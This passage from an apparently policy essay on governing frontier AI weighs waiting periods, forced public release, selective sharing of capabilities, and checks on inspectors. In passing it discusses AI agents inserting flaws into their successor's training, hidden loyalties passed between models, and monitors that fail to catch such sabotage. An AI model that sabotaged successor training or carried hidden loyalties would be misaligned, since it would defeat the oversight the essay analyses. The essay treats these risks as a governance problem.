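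A longer wait would be more useful as time for inspection, because auditors could look for a hidden loyalty before the model could pass it on to a successor. An inspection as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one.

None of this stops a leader from using the model herself. Anthropic has promised not to use a new model for research on improving future models, but an executive could still ask it to find software flaws, plan a lobbying campaign or predict how her directors will vote. She might even find computing power easier to get while the researchers can't use the model.

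A waiting period that forbids only research slows the growth of a company's lead but leaves its leaders free to exploit the lead they have. A rule that listed the permitted uses would restrain them better. During the wait, staff might be allowed to use the model for safety tests, for studying its behaviour and for repairing dangerous software flaws. Any other use would need approval from someone outside management. Companies would object that they would also lose ordinary engineering help, and the rule would need an exception for emergencies.

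### Releasing a model before it builds the next

Patel would keep the waiting period but require the company to release the model while it waits. No model could help build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. He argues that this would teach developers more about alignment, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, slow the race, and prevent an extreme concentration of power in the leading company.

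The difference from Amodei's proposal mattered in practice in late 2026. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety measures caught up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). With only a 14-day wait, Anthropic could use a model that nobody outside the company could buy to work on its successor two weeks after training. Patel's rule would prevent this for as long as the pause lasted.

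Ninety days of public use would also let some competitors catch up. If open-weight models lagged by 64 days, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, anyone could download a model of similar general ability almost a month before the developer could use its own for research. If they lagged by 175 days, as Ergo did, 90 days would not be enough.

Patel would let companies keep safeguards on the public version, such as filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks released models might even refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them for it while American companies wait. He would let Anthropic use Mythos for internal research once Fable, the version with safeguards, had been on sale.

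That concession weakens the rule as a limit on leaders. Insiders would keep the version that hacks without refusing, and rivals would get one that won't help them catch up in research. The rule also wouldn't apply to a model that an executive kept solely for hacking or politics and never used to build another model.

#### When a model is too dangerous to release

One objection to public release, which some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI share, is that it spreads dangerous abilities. A user who tries enough different prompts may get a model to help with a biological weapon, and the company can't take that help back.

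Patel replies that a model too unreliable for the public is also too unreliable to build the next generation of AI. He compares keeping such a model for internal research to leaving a dangerous dog at home with a baby. If the monitors can't catch a user making a weapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents inserting flaws into their successor's training.

This argument is convincing for models that might act on their own, but less so for misuse by people. A perfectly obedient model could be safe with 50 vetted researchers but very dangerous with a billion customers, a few of whom want to kill people. A company can also monitor trusted staff without solving every problem that hostile users create. With such a model, the company would have to choose between spreading the danger and giving up the model's use in research.

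Patel would let the company keep the model private, as long as it didn't use the model for research. The rule therefore doesn't force a dangerous release, but it does create a strong incentive for one, because a company in a race would gain by declaring its safeguards good enough and starting the 90 days. An outside evaluator with no stake in the launch date would have to make that judgment instead.

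### Sharing different capabilities with different people

Forethought compares how the risks of a powerful capability vary with who has it. If nobody has it, nobody can misuse it, but its benefits for medicine and defence are also lost. If one actor has it, that actor may be able to seize power. If everyone has it, some people will use it to cause great harm. If several trusted actors share it, they can keep each other in check while most potential attackers don't have it. Sharing it this way often looks best, but which actors should be included depends on the capability.

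| Capability | Main danger if one company's leaders alone have it | Main danger if everyone has it | Who might share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Their lead grows until nobody can challenge it | Hostile states and careless developers speed up too | Several developers, with outside safety researchers |
| Hacking | They spy on directors and regulators | Criminals break into systems before the owners can repair them | Vetted defenders in many organisations and countries |
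| Military | They gain force that the state can't match | Terrorists and small states gain new weapons | Separate armed services under civilian control, or nobody in the case of biological weapons |
| Strategy | They outplan everyone who could stop them | Many people scheme more effectively | The public |

Strategic advice is the best candidate for wide release because most of the danger comes from one side having much better advice than the other. If a chief executive uses a model to plan how to divide her board, directors with access to the same model can ask it how to respond. A legislator who receives a letter tailored to persuade him can ask the model what its author wants. The leader might still run thousands of copies while her opponents could afford only a few, so boards and legislatures would need a guaranteed share of computing power as well as access to the model.

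The first months of access to a model matter most for hacking. Project Glasswing, with roughly 200 organisations, came close to the group of trusted actors that Forethought describes, but Anthropic chose the members and its own staff had the model first. Insiders would have had a shorter period of exclusive access if an independent body had chosen the members and given some defenders the model on the same day as staff.

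A larger group is also more likely to include a member that lets an attacker in. If each organisation independently has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance that at least one does so within the year is about 87 per cent for 200 organisations (1 − 0.99^200) and about 5 per cent for five. But five organisations might conspire or all depend on the same supplier. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can limit the damage by cutting off a member that misuses it. This gives the company's leader power over the other members, unless someone else has to agree before she cuts anyone off.

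Research is the hardest capability to share. Although several developers with equally good models could watch each other, they would have more reason to race and would find it harder to slow down for safety. Letting outside safety researchers use the model to look for hidden loyalties would give the public some protection without starting another race, because the researchers would not need to train a competing model.

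These distinctions work only if a company can separate the capabilities of a single general model. Anthropic's separate Fable and Mythos versions show that this is partly possible. No company can do it reliably once the weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards. A developer can therefore share strategic advice with everyone through a model it runs itself, but doing so through a model that anyone can download is much riskier.

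### Who would control the inspectors

Each of these measures gives someone new power. An inspector learns what a company can do, an agency that sets waiting periods can hold one developer back, and an official who chooses the trusted actors can leave his critics out. Amodei goes further and wants the government to be able to block a model's commercial release, internal training or internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

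Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk is so poor. He sees "many huge problems" with such a power but still thinks it is better than letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

A district court found that officials had used other powers to punish Anthropic for its criticism. With a veto over internal models, the same officials could have stopped the company's research as well as its sales to the government. They could also have given an ally's company exclusive access by blocking everyone else. Amodei wrote in a June essay that governments have "grave powers" and that it is usually best if they don't use them too hastily.

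A single agency under the president could act quickly, hire specialists and handle secrets, but the president could also replace its head with someone loyal. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who look for misconduct inside federal departments. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An independent commission with members from both parties and fixed terms would be harder to capture, provided the courts let those terms stand.

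Congress is harder for one person to control, and its committees can demand documents and question witnesses in public. But hundreds of legislators can't decide which model a company may use next week, and the president's party may protect him if it holds the majority. Congress would be most useful if it set the rules in advance and received a copy of every decision, which members of both parties were entitled to see.

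Courts can overrule officials who break those rules, but they are slow and depend on what the parties tell them. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, usually hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the government's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The court's judges had approved all four applications. A court that reviewed secret orders about AI models should therefore hear from the company and an independent expert as well as the agency.

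Outside evaluators can supply that expert. A president can't dismiss them, and they can tell the public if an order doesn't fit the evidence. But they can't stop anyone, and they may depend on a company or a grant-maker for money. If several evaluators inspected each company and a levy on the whole industry funded them, a leader or an official would have to influence all of them.

State governments could be a further check. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports Amodei's view that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. California could then keep inspecting internal use even if a president told federal inspectors to ignore it. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, so that an official can't protect an allied company by certifying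 that it has followed the rules.

Inspectors' access also needs limits. They may have to read logs of an executive's model use and test what a model can do, but they have no reason to use it for an official's political campaign. If the company and a second government body both keep records of what inspectors ask the model, an official can't secretly turn a right to inspect into private access.

Suppose an official wants to stop a company whose founder has criticised him and leave an ally's company alone. If he runs the only agency involved, his signature is enough. A divided system could let the agency impose a 14-day hold in an emergency but require a court to approve anything longer. The order would have to state a capability threshold that applies to every developer, and evaluators at both companies would send the court their results. If the ally's model is just as dangerous, the judge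 and the official's opponents in Congress will see that he left it out.
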